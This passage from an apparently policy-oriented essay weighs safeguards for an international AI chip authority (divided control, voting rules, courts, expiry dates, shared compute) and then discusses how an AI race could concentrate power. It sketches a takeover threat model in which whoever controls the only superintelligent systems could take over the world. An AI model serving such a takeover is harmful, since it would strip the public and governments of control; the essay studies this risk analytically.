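| Narrow mandate | The authority may regulate large stocks of chips and nothing else | It cannot respond when small clusters or new algorithms become dangerous |
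| Divided control | No single government can use the authority against its rivals | A violator needs only enough friends to block a decision |
| Expiry date | Members can let a bad authority lapse | A cheat can wait for the end or vote against renewal |
| Courts | States and companies can challenge an unjust order | Hearings take time and may expose secret sources |
| Shared access to compute | Many countries keep enough AI to resist domination | Inspectors have more sites to watch, and more states could break out |

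The drawbacks of divided control depend on the voting rule. Suppose five independent officials must decide whether to shut down a data centre. Each has a 90 per cent chance of approving a justified order and a 30 per cent chance of approving an abusive one.

| Approvals needed | Justified orders that pass | Abusive orders that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides alone | 90 per cent | 30 per cent |
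| Three of five | 99 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Four of five | 92 per cent | 3 per cent |
| All five | 59 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

Requiring four of five officials to approve an action prevents abuse better than trusting one official, and enforces the rules more reliably, but only if the five judge independently. If three of them took orders from the same government, that government could block any action and would need only one more vote to approve an abusive one. The United States and China would also have to accept being outvoted, which neither has shown any willingness to do.

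Court hearings would use up part of the response window. In Gan's example, a two-month hearing would shorten the agreement by eight months. The authority could avoid most of this loss by switching off the disputed chips at once and letting a court decide afterwards whether to restore them. A wrongly accused company would then lose money rather than have its buildings bombed.

An expiry date restrains an authority only if the authority cannot ignore it. Ancient Rome traditionally limited its dictators to six months, but Sulla and then Caesar, both backed by armies, held the office without a time limit. The best protection is therefore to leave armed force with the member states, though the authority would then no longer be a world government.

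Plan A relies heavily on shared access. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leading company. Since the plan makes research public, these companies could all build similar AI. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts that concentrate power, such as the ban on open-weight models, and drop the parts that spread it. Even if governments kept their word, more equal compute would shorten the response window, as it does in Gan's model.

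### How a race could concentrate power

Letting the race continue would also concentrate power. The AI Futures Project expects that if companies manage to control superintelligent AI, a tiny group or even one person will command the world's only superintelligences for some months. Some of the options those systems gave them would amount to taking over the world. Alexander describes a more ordinary route, in which one company wins the AI market as Google won internet search and then collects the income that now goes to workers. Its government might gradually merge with it or seize it, or the company might overthrow the government. According to the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, large technology companies are already using their power to reshape markets and public institutions.

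Caplan was sceptical of such a takeover in 2008, arguing in reply to a suggestion from Bostrom that modern communications would spread an AI breakthrough before its discoverer could use it to dominate the world. The record so far fits his view, since Chinese developers have stayed roughly a year behind American ones despite having far fewer chips. But a lead of a few months could matter much more if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

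The case against a chip authority also depends partly on whether rivals can catch up with whoever controls the best AI. If they can't, a world authority could dominate everyone, but so could a company or a country. If they always can, both dangers are smaller.

The winner of a race would have superintelligence to help it keep power, while an authority enforcing a halt would have only weaker AI, at least at first. But the authority would begin with a legal monopoly and an army, whereas a company that won the race would have to defeat or outmanoeuvre governments that still had armies. A halt agreed between the United States and China, without a world army to enforce it, would partly avoid both dangers, because neither country could easily gain a decisive lead and each would remain outside the other's control. However, it would not stop either government from using the AI it already has against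 its own people.
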